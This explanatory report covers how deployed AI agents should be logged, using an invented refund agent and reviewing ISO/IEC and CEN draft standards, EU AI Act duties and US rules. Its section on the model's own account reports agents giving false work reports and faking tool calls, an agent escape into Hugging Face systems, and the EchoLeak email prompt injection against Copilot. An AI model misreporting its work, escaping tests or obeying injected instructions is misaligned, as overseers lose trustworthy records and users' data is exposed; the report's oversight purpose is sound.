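# Operational Logs for Deployed AI Systems: Recording Decisions, Events and Interactions with Other IT Systems

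## What an operational log is and what it is for

An operational log records what an AI system decided while people were using it, what happened to it, which outside information it relied on and which other computer systems it interacted with. Programmers have kept logs of ordinary software for decades, mainly to find faults. AI systems need logs for this too, but people also need them to find out why a system acted as it did. Many AI systems are now agents, meaning that a language model takes actions, such as sending an email or paying out money, as well as answering questions. Often nobody watches each step, so if someone asks a month later why the system made a payment, the log may be the only evidence left.

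In an invented example, a shop that sells in several currencies uses an AI agent to handle refunds. For each case, the agent looks up the purchase in an order database, fetches a rate from an exchange-rate service if the customer paid in a foreign currency, and instructs a payment system to send the money. It handles 20,000 cases a day, about one every four seconds, which is too many for any employee to follow individually.

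### The basic terms

An event is something that happens in or to the AI system at a definite time, such as the agent approving a refund, a new version of the model going live, or the exchange-rate service stops responding. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft logging standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines an event more broadly as any change of states or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. Including expected changes is useful because, if the shop expects a new exchange rate every minute and one does not arrive, a log of only things that happened would not show the gap.

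The main reference on log records is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), draft international standard 24970 on AI system logging. It defines a log as an object "used to store information on AI system events" and a log entry as the log's basic unit. An entry typically has a timestamp, a source (the component, person or outside system that produced it), a code for the type of event, and the content. It can also have a severity level. An entry from the refund agent might give 08:12:07 as the time, "payment request" as the type, and the order number, the sum and the payment system's reply as the content. The source is the field designers most easily neglect, but without it a reader who finds "refund completed" cannot tell whether the words came from the payment system or from the model's message to the customer.

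A transcript is the full sequence of inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results in one run of the agent. A tool call is a request by the model to read from or act on another system. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives much the same definition of a transcript and lists "trace" and "trajectory" as other names for it. In the shop, one transcript covers one refund case. A log must also cover events that belong to no single case, such as an overnight model update or the payment system's own booking of a transfer.

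A trace identifier links these records. It is a label shared by all entries that belong to one task, across all the systems involved. Several refund cases run at the same time, so timestamps alone will not show which transfer belongs to which conversation. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) describes the usual arrangement as a tree, with the run at the root and every model call and tool call beneath it.

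ISO/IEC also distinguishes between logging, monitoring and auditing. Logging is making the record. Monitoring is the ongoing observation and assessment of the system, by people or automated tools, to detect relevant events. An audit is a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering evidence and judging it against set criteria. In the shop, the software writes an entry for every refund (logging), an alarm goes off when the average refund jumps (monitoring), and the following spring an outside firm compares 500 refunds with the shop's written policy (auditing). The alarm is of little use unless entries arrive within minutes, while the auditors need entries to be available and intact months later.

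### Where the entries come from

A deployed AI system has several parts, and each can supply evidence that the others lack.

| Part | Its job in the refund agent | What it can contribute to the log |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the case and chooses the next step | Answers, tool calls and reasoning text (the intermediate text a model writes before it answers or acts) |
| Harness | The ordinary software around the model: assembles its input, runs its tool calls, returns its output | The exact input and output of every model call, the version in use, timings, errors and retries |
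| Tools | Functions the model can request, such as "issue refund" | The arguments received, the result or the error code |
| Data sources | Order database, exchange-rate service | The value supplied and its date |
| Human reviewers | Employees who approve or overrule refunds | The approval or override, who made it and why |
| Outside IT systems | Payment system, the customer's bank | Their own record of the transaction |

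The boundaries are loose. The exchange-rate service, for instance, is both a data source and an outside system that keeps logs of its own.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies store complete inputs and outputs for every component by default, not just for the model. In one of its examples, a programming agent fails to fix a bug because it never sees all the error messages in the terminal (the text window where programs report their results). The fault lies in the harness, which did not pass all the messages on. Someone who read only the model's inputs and outputs would conclude that the model was bad at fixing bugs. Finding the missing messages requires comparing a record of what the terminal produced with a record of what the model received.

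### Why the model's own account is not enough

Letting the agent write the log, by summarising what it did at the end of each case, would be easier but less reliable. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who delegate work to coding agents rarely follow each action, so the agent's closing report often becomes the main account of what was changed. The paper compares 435 such reports from real sessions with the recorded actions and finds at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In one session, the agent said its repair "ensures tables exist" in a database, but its routine had discarded every command it was supposed to run, and the user met the same errors after restarting the server.

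Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured the gap under controlled conditions. They gave twelve models up to five review tasks, such as auditing the code of a billing service, and checked the transcripts to see which files each agent had opened. A file counted if even one line unique to it appeared. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, although all the files together would have fitted into the model's input. Of the final reports on those incomplete runs, 80.4% were misleading. About half of the incomplete runs ended with a claim to have reviewed everything, and roughly another quarter ended without mentioning that any files were unread. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, and within a model family the more capable models did no better.

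Those rates should not be applied to refund cases. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they make no claim about intent. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) provides the closest evidence for customer service. It examined 9,876 simulated conversations with somewhat older models. The test software compared the final state of the database with what the task required, so it could verify whether, for example, a return existed. The agents failed 895 of 4,029 retail tasks, and in 47% of those failures the closing message still claimed that an action had been completed. That is about one retail conversation in ten. In the telecom tasks, only 3% of failures ended with such a claim. The simulated telecom customer could check the result independently, which may explain the difference, though Advani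 wants evidence from more such settings before calling it the cause.

The harness is better placed than the model to write the log because it carries out the actions. A language model can only write text that requests a payment. The harness reads the request, calls the payment system, receives the reply and inserts it into the model's next input. It can log each of these steps, whatever the model states afterwards. Nothing in the process forces the model's closing summary to agree with the earlier steps. The summary still belongs in the log because it records what the customer heard, but the entry should name the model as its source.

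A harness record can show that the agent requested a refund and that the payment system replied "accepted", but whether the money moved has to be checked in the payment system's books. Anthropic makes the same distinction for a flight-booking agent, where the outcome is the reservation in the database, not the agent's statement that it made one. The record also has to be kept where the model cannot tamper with it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into agents that broke out of a test and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

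### Four kinds of record

ISO/IEC lists eight things a log can contain, including sensor data, error messages and notes that people add by hand. Someone setting up a log will find it easier to start from the questions people will use it to answer. Those people include the operators who keep the system running from hour to hour; the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority (here, the shop); regulators; the people affected by the system's decisions; and investigators who examine what went wrong after a failure. Most of their questions fall into four groups.

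The affected person usually asks about a decision. A customer who paid €60 for a coat and got €40 back, for example, wants to know why. To answer, the shop needs a record of the agent's choice, the information it had and the rules that applied. ISO/IEC counts a choice as a decision whether the system makes it alone or with a human in the process, so a refund that an employee approved also needs an entry. The deployer also needs these records to check whether the agent is applying the shop's policy across many refunds.

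Explaining a decision requires knowing the state of the system that made it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later call unsuitable. Investigators would need to know which version of the model was live that day, which prompt templates and settings were active, and who had approved them. According to the paper, many companies have this information scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and email threads.

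The second kind of information to record is therefore updates and disruptions, which help show whether the system was in the condition everyone assumed. Operators need to know this during a fault, and regulators need to know something similar later. CEN ties traceability to verifying that a system was operating as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. Small changes matter too, and a log that noted only new versions of the model would miss a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer supplies with every use. Ezell and colleagues recall that in May 2025, after such a change, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

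The third kind is external values, meaning anything the system takes from outside and relies on, such as a sensor reading, a retrieved document or an exchange rate. These entries help show whether the system was working from the right facts, which matters most to investigators and to the deployer, who has to correct the results. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that bases its advice on each user's order history. Occasionally a limit on the number of requests blocks the lookup, and the agent gives generic advice instead. The user sees a fluent answer either way, so only a log entry for the failed lookup shows which case occurred. It is safest to record each value when the system uses it, because the source may change. An exchange-rate service consulted in the evening, for example, may no longer show the figure the system received at ten that morning.

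Finally, an operational log records the AI system's interactions with other systems: what it read there, what it changed, and what came back. The people who run those systems will ask for this information, and so will investigators. In 2025 researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything, a flaw Microsoft has since fixed. Ezell and colleagues argue that to establish how the attack worked and whether the fix was adequate, investigators would need the email that entered the system, the intermediate prompts and the agent's outputs. They would have the email only if someone had recorded what came in from the mail system.

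One event can fall into several of these categories. For example, a failed call to the exchange-rate service is an interaction, a disruption and a missing external value. A single entry is enough if it records the information each category requires.

### Two events and 312 wrong refunds

In the invented shop, a new version of the refund agent's model goes live at 02:00. The exchange-rate service fails at 09:14 that day and stays down until 11:40. The shop later discovers that 312 customers received too much money.

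Either event could be responsible. The new model might apply the refund policy more generously than the old one, or make mistakes in converting currencies. The outage might have left the agent using a wrong exchange rate. A log with one entry for the update and one for the outage would show little more than their order. Ojewale and colleagues make the more general point that a trail of records can show the order of events without showing that one caused another.

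The shop can't identify the cause from the number of cases either. At an even pace, the agent handles about 18,000 cases between the update and midnight, and about 2,000 during the outage. Both figures are far larger than 312, so whichever event was the cause, it harmed only some of the cases it could have reached. The shop still has to find out which event was responsible and how those 312 customers differed from the rest.

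## What laws and standards require

In the European Union, the shop with the 312 wrong refunds probably had no duty under AI law to log its refund agent. The main law, the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), requires logs only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Refunding a coat falls under neither of the Act's two high-risk categories. The first, in Annex III, is based on a system's use. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. The second, in Annex I, is based on the product a system belongs to, and covers AI that serves as a safety component in goods such as lifts and medical devices.

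A system can become high-risk without any change to its software. If the shop began using the agent to decide which customers may pay in instalments, it would be assessing their creditworthiness, which is on the Annex III list. The provider is normally the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. But under Article 25, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. The shop would then have to make sure the agent could log what the Act requires. The original provider would have to give the shop documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

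### When the duties begin

None of the Act's logging duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postpones them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the rules on building, explaining and keeping logs and on showing them to authorities.

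According to the amending law, the duties were postponed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. Cuatrecasas reports that the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had wanted the start date to depend on its confirming that standards were available. Parliament and the member states' governments insisted on fixed dates. The duties will therefore begin in December 2027 whether or not a standard is finished.

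Systems already on the market get a further exemption. If the first unit of a recruitment tool goes on sale in November 2027, its maker can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. A significant change to the design ends the exemption. The original Act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification". CEN, following the Act, defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A provider that relies on the exemption needs dated records of its design changes to prove it still qualifies. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

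Under the amending law, most of the AI Act does not apply to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements, including the one on keeping logs, to the EU's Machinery Regulation. These requirements are to apply by 2 August 2028.

### What the system must be able to record

Article 12 concerns system design, so it applies to the provider. The European Commission's *Article 12* states that a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. Relying on staff to write up what happened would not be enough.

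Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires the log to help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or may have undergone a substantial modification, help the provider monitor the product after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use. If a tool that ranks job applicants begins to score older people lower after an update, the log should make it possible to connect the drop with the update. The provider should be able to look for the same pattern among its other customers, and the employer to notice it in its own hiring. Article 12 does not specify which events the log must record to make this possible.

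It is specific about one kind of system only. Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, typically by comparing their faces with a database. These systems must at least be able to log:

- the date and time at which each use began and ended
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

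If the police stop someone because of a false match, an investigator can use these four items to find the image, the database and the officers who confirmed the match. The minimum leaves out inputs that produced no match, which protects passers-by but also means that the logs may contain no image of a wanted person whom the system missed. It also omits the software version and the similarity score, so an investigator could not tell from the four items alone whether an update had made false matches more common. A provider would have to add both under the general duty.

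Article 13 requires the provider's instructions for use to describe, where relevant, how deployers can properly collect, store and interpret the logs. For example, an employer that finds "code 47" beside a rejected application can do little to monitor the system unless the instructions explain the code.

### Who keeps the logs, and who can see them

The Act divides the work between provider and deployer as follows.

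| Task | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Making logs possible | Builds in the capability (Article 12) and explains it (Article 13) | Uses the system according to the instructions (Article 26) |
| Keeping logs | Keeps those under its control for at least six months (Article 19) | Keeps those under its control for at least six months (Article 26) |
| Answering authorities | Gives access to logs on a reasoned request (Article 21) | Cooperates with the authorities (Article 26) |
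| Watching the system in use | Runs a post-market monitoring system (Article 72) | Monitors operation, reports risks and suspends use if necessary (Article 26) |
| Serious incidents | Reports to the authorities (Article 73) | Immediately informs the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities (Article 26) |

The retention rules in activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26* are nearly identical, and both depend on who controls the logs. The provider has most of the logs if it hosts the system, and an employer has them if it runs the software on its own machines. With an agent, a third company that supplies the model may hold some of the logs. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with such suppliers about the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are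 exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. The provider and supplier can use this agreement to settle who keeps the record of each model call, because neither retention rule obliges a company to keep logs it does not control.

The retention period must be at least six months and suit the system's purpose, though other laws, particularly data-protection law, can change it. Banks and other financial institutions covered by EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires.

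Six months of retention will be too short for many uses. A rejected job applicant may learn only after eight months that others had the same experience. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, supervises many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms. Under the amended Act, it can fine these companies up to five years after an infringement. It can also order them to retain data, but this will not recover data they have already deleted. CEN's draft standard addresses part of the problem by requiring that, where a possible harm is irreversible, retention last until the harm can be identified and attributed.

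Under Article 21, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*, authorities must make a reasoned request to see a provider's logs, and the provider must then give them access to the logs it controls. Deployers have a general duty to cooperate with authorities, but the Act has no equivalent provision about access to their logs. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, request logs through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on the market. That authority can then ask the provider or the deployer for them. Fundamental rights bodies can also ask a company directly where other laws give them that power.

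### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, including data from deployers. The Commission was going to impose a common template for the monitoring plan, but the amending law replaces this with guidance and a voluntary template. These are due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties for high-risk systems begin, so providers will have to settle most of their logging design before they see them.

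Article 73 sets the tightest deadlines, which apply to reporting serious incidents. These include death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. According to RGPD's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives shorter limits of ten days where the incident may have caused a death and two days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

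A log that takes three weeks to extract from a supplier would miss all of these deadlines. Before informing the authorities, the provider also may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that fixes the fault overnight and overwrites the old version may break this rule and lose its evidence.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the incident-reporting duty took effect on 2 August 2026, since the postponement covers only parts of Chapter III and incident reporting is in Chapter IX. But the article that defines high-risk systems is among those postponed, and the exemption for systems already on the market covers the whole Act. On a plain reading, the duty is in force but applies to almost no one before December 2027. A cautious provider would still prepare to report now.

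### How the two logging standards divide the work

Two draft standards are meant to turn the EU AI Act's logging duties into specifications. ISO/IEC 24970 describes logging for AI systems in general, and CEN's prEN 18229-1 connects logging to Article 12 of the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) traces this division to the Vienna Agreement of 1991, under which the international and European standards bodies avoid developing the same standard twice. ISO supplies the technical foundation where experts already agree, and CEN places it in the European legal framework.

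The international draft covers what can trigger a log entry, what the entry contains, and how to store the log and control access to it. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an error entry must include the error code, its severity, the operation that failed, any retries, the fallback mechanism and the steps to recovery. An engineer could turn these directly into database fields. The European draft starts from the law, grouping events by the purposes in Article 12 and giving separate clauses to each of the four items in the biometric minimum. Under it, the provider decides how much traceability a system needs in view of the harm it could do. The draft also cites ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, which makes some or all of the international text part of the European standard's requirements.

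If the shop became the provider of a credit-scoring agent, it would use the European standard to establish that it must log signs of a substantial modification, and the international standard to design the log entry.

Both standards are voluntary. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request to support a particular EU law. Once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A provider can comply in another way, but it then has to demonstrate compliance without the presumption. The presumption is meant to come through the European standard, which has an annex matching its clauses to the Act. Following ISO/IEC 24970 alone would be good evidence of careful work,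 but it would not give a provider the presumption unless the Commission cited that standard too.

Neither standard appears to have been published by early December 2026. Smith reported in June that the international text had reached the final-draft stage and that the European one had gone out for enquiry, the round in which national standards bodies comment. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists the international text as a final draft, and in mid-November the German standards institute DIN still listed its adoption of ISO/IEC 24970 as a project. In Europe, prEN 18229-1 is due to be published on 30 May 2027 and the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 on 14 June 2027. If those dates hold, the Commission will have about six months to cite the standards and providers will have the same time to adapt.

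The only public text of ISO/IEC 24970 is a preview of the 2025 draft, and the preview ends partway through the clause on design. A team that starts from this text should keep its log format easy to change.

### Two sectors with exact rules

Cars and financial trading had detailed logging rules before the AI Act. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself in its lane. The AI Act leaves cars to their own legislation, so this regulation, rather than Article 12, determines what the car must record.

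Each vehicle needs a data storage system for automated driving. It makes an entry when the driving system is switched on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre, begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre because the driver has not responded, or detects a collision or severe failure. Each entry has a date, a time accurate to within one second and, where relevant, a reason, such as the driver overriding the system by steering. The software version must also be available. The records are meant to show whether the person or the system was driving at a given moment. One-second accuracy is usually enough for this, and camera images are unnecessary.

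The regulation sets no retention period. It leaves availability to national law and lets the newest entries overwrite the oldest when the memory is full. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires deletion after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. This keeps useful records longer without storing everyone's journeys for three years.

High-frequency traders use algorithms to send large numbers of orders within fractions of a second, and a regulator who suspects manipulation needs to know which order came first. Under EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589, these firms must record every order immediately after submitting it, record any later changes and cancellations, and keep the records for five years. The records must identify the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision. Firms that trade by algorithm must also record what each material change to their software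 was, when they made it, who made it and who approved it.

Trading systems need far more accurate clocks than cars do. The EU standard introduced in 2017 allowed clocks to deviate from universal time by at most 100 microseconds for high-frequency trading and one millisecond for most other automated trading. If clocks recorded only whole seconds, thousands of orders could share a timestamp and their sequence would be lost. The EU has since revised its clock rules, so a firm setting up a system now needs the figures from the current text.

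### The United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 12. Its logging duties come from rules for particular sectors and states, most of which apply to software whether or not it contains AI. For example, the security rule under the health-privacy law HIPAA requires hospitals and insurers to have mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems holding electronic health information. The rule covers an AI agent that opens a patient's file just as it covers an employee who does so. California's employment regulations address automation directly. Since October 2025, they have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, compared with the EU's six-month minimum for logs.

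The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance that many companies follow voluntarily. Its AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 recommends monitoring systems in production but does not specify log entries. NIST's security catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, is more useful for someone building a log, although it is older and not about AI. It lets each organisation choose which events to log but requires every record to establish the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the people or things involved. Federal agencies have to apply the catalogue to their systems.

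Guidance specific to agents is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, NIST began an initiative on standards for AI agents and published a concept paper on their identity and authorisation. The paper invited comments on matters such as how to link a logged action to the agent that took it and to the person on whose authority the agent acted, but it set no logging requirements.

### Whether Article 12 is too vague to build from

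Article 12 requires the system to log events "relevant for" three purposes, but two competent teams could build very different logs for the same recruitment tool and both believe they had complied. One might store every score with the text that produced it, while the other stored only errors and version changes. Neither could be sure until an authority objected, possibly years after the design was settled. The EU postponed the rules partly because the standards were late, which supports the complaint that Article 12 is too vague, since engineers would have needed the standards less if they could build directly from the requirement.

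Defenders of the open wording can argue that a fixed list suits only systems that do similar tasks. The biometric minimum would be useless for a recruitment tool, which has no reference database and produces no matches. The list for cars works because every vehicle under the regulation performs the same narrow task, but the UN still had to add lane-change events when it extended the regulation to automated lane changes. High-risk AI ranges from exam marking to border control. According to ISO/IEC's draft, developers often learn what they need to log only once a system is running, so a list fixed by law would date quickly.

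This is a good argument against a fixed list of events, but it does not explain why the Act sets no minimum content for each entry. NIST's catalogue leaves the choice of events open but still requires every record to give the time, source and outcome. The EU could have required the same for all high-risk systems, along with the software version, without predicting what an exam-marking tool might do wrong. Those basics now depend on standards that are unfinished and voluntary.

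The vagueness makes compliance harder to prove, but a provider can still start work now. ISO/IEC's draft requires the technical documentation to explain and justify the criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which of those to log. It also calls for a justification of the timestamps' accuracy and a description of what the system does when the log's memory is full. The provider can organize its justification for the choice of events under Article 12's three purposes. If an authority later disagrees with that choice, it will at least have reasons to examine, and the provider can show that it left an event out deliberately.

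## Choosing which events to log

The easiest way to build a log is to record whatever the software already reports. For the refund agent, this could produce thousands of entries about response times and none about why a customer got €40 instead of €60. A more reliable procedure starts from what could go wrong:

1. List the harms and disputes that could arise.
2. Write the question an investigator would ask about each one.
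3. Name the log entry that would answer it.
4. Decide what triggers the entry and how much detail it needs.

AESIA's *12 records guide* (2025), non-binding advice from Spain's AI supervisor, similarly tells companies to review their measures against each risk and decide which need a recorded event as evidence. This identifies entries that a list of harms could miss. For example, if the shop requires an employee to approve every refund above €500, it needs an entry showing each approval. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, also suggests saving work by asking the developers whether an existing log already captures an event before defining a new one.

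The list should cover more than the harms that concern regulators. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* defines harm as damage to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights, and counts damage to property only where it can lead to one of those. An overpaid refund would probably not qualify, even though the shop loses money.

Two rows of the shop's list might look like this:

| Harm or dispute | Investigator's question | Entry | Trigger | Level of detail |
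|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer returns a €60 coat and gets €40 | Which rule did the agent apply, and to which facts? | Refund decision | Every decision, including refusals | Amount, rule and main facts; the model's full input and output for a limited time |
| A customer who paid in a foreign currency gets too much | Which exchange rate did the agent use, and where did it come from? | Exchange rate used | Every use of a rate, whether fresh or stored | The rate, its date and its source |

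Suppose a customer expects a €60 refund for a coat, but an AI agent refunds only €40. A log entry reading "refund completed, €40" would not help settle the dispute, because the customer already knows the amount. The agent may have deducted €20 because the coat came back late, so the entry needs to include the return date and the rule the agent applied. Refused refunds also need log entries, because they leave no trace in the payment system.

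Logging every use of an exchange rate covers both failed lookups and silent switches to a stored rate. A log of failed lookups alone would show that the service was down, but the shop also needs to know which rate the agent used in the meantime. If the agent switched to a stored rate, the conversion would produce no error.

Writing the question first can also reveal events that a developer would not otherwise think to record. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a health system whose AI assistant drafts notes on patients' visits for doctors to check. Months later, staff notice delays in following up abnormal test results. Investigators would want to know how often doctors accepted the drafts with few changes. They could not work this out from "draft created" and "note saved" entries unless the log also recorded what the doctor changed in between.

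### What triggers an entry

ISO/IEC's draft, which circulates in Europe as CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), sorts triggers into three groups:

- **Operation** covers the system's routine work and its faults. The triggers include user requests and their outcomes, software errors, unusual inputs and possible attacks. In the shop, a customer's request for a refund triggers one entry and the agent's decision triggers another.
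- **Automated monitoring** covers what other software notices about the system, such as unwanted bias, inputs of a kind the system was not built for, or drift (a gradual change in the model's performance). For example, a nightly program might find that customers in one country get smaller refunds for the same goods. No single refund would have triggered that entry.
- **Human oversight** covers interventions by people, as VDE explains. An employee who raises a refund from €40 to €60 triggers an entry of this kind.

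None of the draft's trigger headings covers system updates, so an organization that copied them could fail to record the deployment of a new model. CEN covers updates with a separate group for events that may indicate a substantial modification. The trigger groups are therefore more useful for checking a finished list than for replacing the procedure.

ISO/IEC also distinguishes four ways of timing entries. Each has a different blind spot.

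| Type of logging | When it makes an entry | Use in the refund agent | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | All the time | Response times and memory use | Produces a lot of data, little of it about any one refund |
| Event-driven | When something happens | A refund decision or a failed lookup | Makes no entry when an expected event fails to happen |
| Scheduled | At fixed intervals | A test request to the exchange-rate service every minute | Misses problems that begin and end between two checks |
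| Conditional | When a value crosses a threshold or breaks a rule | An alert when a refund exceeds the purchase price | Misses problems below the threshold |

The refund agent needs event-driven logging for its decisions and payments, with scheduled checks to cover quiet periods. If no customer asked for a foreign-currency refund between 09:14 and 09:30, an event-driven log would show the exchange-rate outage starting 16 minutes later than it did. A check every minute would find it by 09:15. Conditional logging is useful for alerts but risky as the only record. For example, a €45 refund to a customer who was due €40 for the €60 coat would not set off the alert in the table.

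### How risk decides what to log

ISO/IEC requires providers to consider risk when they decide which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant events to log. Detection is easy to overlook. Suppose the exchange-rate service keeps replying normally but sends yesterday's rate. Nothing fails, so the log will show no problem unless the shop has written code to compare the rate's date with today's. The shop has reason to write that code because a wrong rate costs money, but it has no comparable reason to detect how long customers pause while typing.

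The draft also calls for logging inputs and outputs often enough to manage the risk, as far as technically feasible. Its example is logging more frequently during a cyberattack.

The provider must use the technical documentation to justify its choice of events and the accuracy of its timestamps, and to state what happens if logging fails. It must also explain and justify any limits on memory, storage and processing power, and any privacy constraints. It must recommend how often and how widely to monitor and log relevant events, and specify how people and automated monitoring interact with the AI system, how the AI system connects to other systems, and which data structures the log uses. The provider must also refer to related legal requirements and include security considerations and retention policies.

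The shop's table of harms can supply much of the justification, since each row gives the reason for an entry. The documentation should also include rows that the shop considered and rejected.

### An entry for every consequential event

An event is consequential if it affects a person, moves money, alters data in another system or changes how the agent works. Every such event needs a log entry, even if the operator keeps the bulky content associated with it in only some cases.

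If the log recorded only one refund in ten, chosen at random, it would contain about 31 of the 312 overpaid refunds. That might be enough to find the cause, but the shop could not use the log to identify the other 281 customers. It would also have no record for about nine in ten of the customers who complain. In a complete log, a payment without an entry is a sign that something has gone wrong. In a sampled log, a missing entry might only mean that the refund never happened or fell outside the sample. Sampling is still a sensible way to choose which cases people review.

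*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes an AI tool for finding gaps in compliance with the AI Act, treats logging only a sample of events as a gap. This is an interpretation, since Article 12 does not mention sampling. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a more specific rule from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. OWASP says that for security-critical actions a system takes proactively, audit logs should record who approved the action, when, with what parameters and with what outcome.

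The shop can choose among three levels of detail for each event. A basic entry gives the time, source, type and outcome. A detailed entry adds the values behind the event, such as the purchase price and the rule applied. Full content is the exact text of the model's input and output, including the system prompt, the customer's messages and any documents the agent retrieved. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests choosing a level by checking whether the recorded details are enough to reconstruct each event and the chain of events around it.

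### How much data this produces

Suppose each refund case produces 12 entries of 2 kilobytes (KB) and three model calls with 30 KB of full content each. A kilobyte holds about 1,000 characters of plain English text. At 20,000 cases a day, the totals are:

| | Per case | Per day | Over 183 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 24 KB | 0.48 GB | 88 GB |
| Model-call content | 90 KB | 1.80 GB | 329 GB |
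| Total | 114 KB | 2.28 GB | 417 GB |

The period of 183 days is about six months, the AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems. Dropping the model-call content would save 79% of the space. The remaining entries would still show how much the agent refunded, when, under which rule and at which exchange rate. They would leave other questions open:

- Did the customer's message contain instructions that misled the model?
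- Did the harness pass on the whole refund policy, or cut off the end?
- Did the model misread the return date, or receive the wrong one?

If all 312 overpayments used the same outdated exchange rate, the shop could probably tell from the log entries alone. But if the new model was at fault, the shop would want to run the same inputs through the old model and compare the results, which it can do only if it has kept the inputs.

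### Logging everything or logging selectively

The main reason to log everything is that nobody knows in advance all the questions they will use the logs to answer. The ISO/IEC draft acknowledges this and adds that an event's relevance can change as users' needs, operating conditions or interactions with other AI systems change. An operator can later delete content it doesn't need, but it can't recover content it never stored.

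Cost is a weak objection at the shop's scale. At an assumed price of three US cents per gigabyte a month, storing all 417 GB would cost about $12.50 a month. Cost would matter more for an agent that processes video or works for hours on each task.

Logging can also slow a system down, as the draft warns. The harness can limit the delay by writing a small entry before it sends a payment and saving the bulky content afterwards. A crash between the two writes could lose the content, but the shop would still have evidence that the agent tried to pay. This small delay is probably acceptable for an agent that handles a case every four seconds, but it might not be for a high-frequency trading system.

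An investigator rarely has to read all 240,000 log entries the agent makes in a day, which would take one person 333 hours at five seconds each. With a trace identifier, one search finds the 12 entries for a disputed refund. The volume causes more trouble when it sets off alerts that nobody has time to check, so the shop should log far more events than it sends alerts about.

Privacy is the most serious objection to keeping full content. The model's inputs contain customers' names, addresses and anything else they chose to write, and every stored copy could leak.

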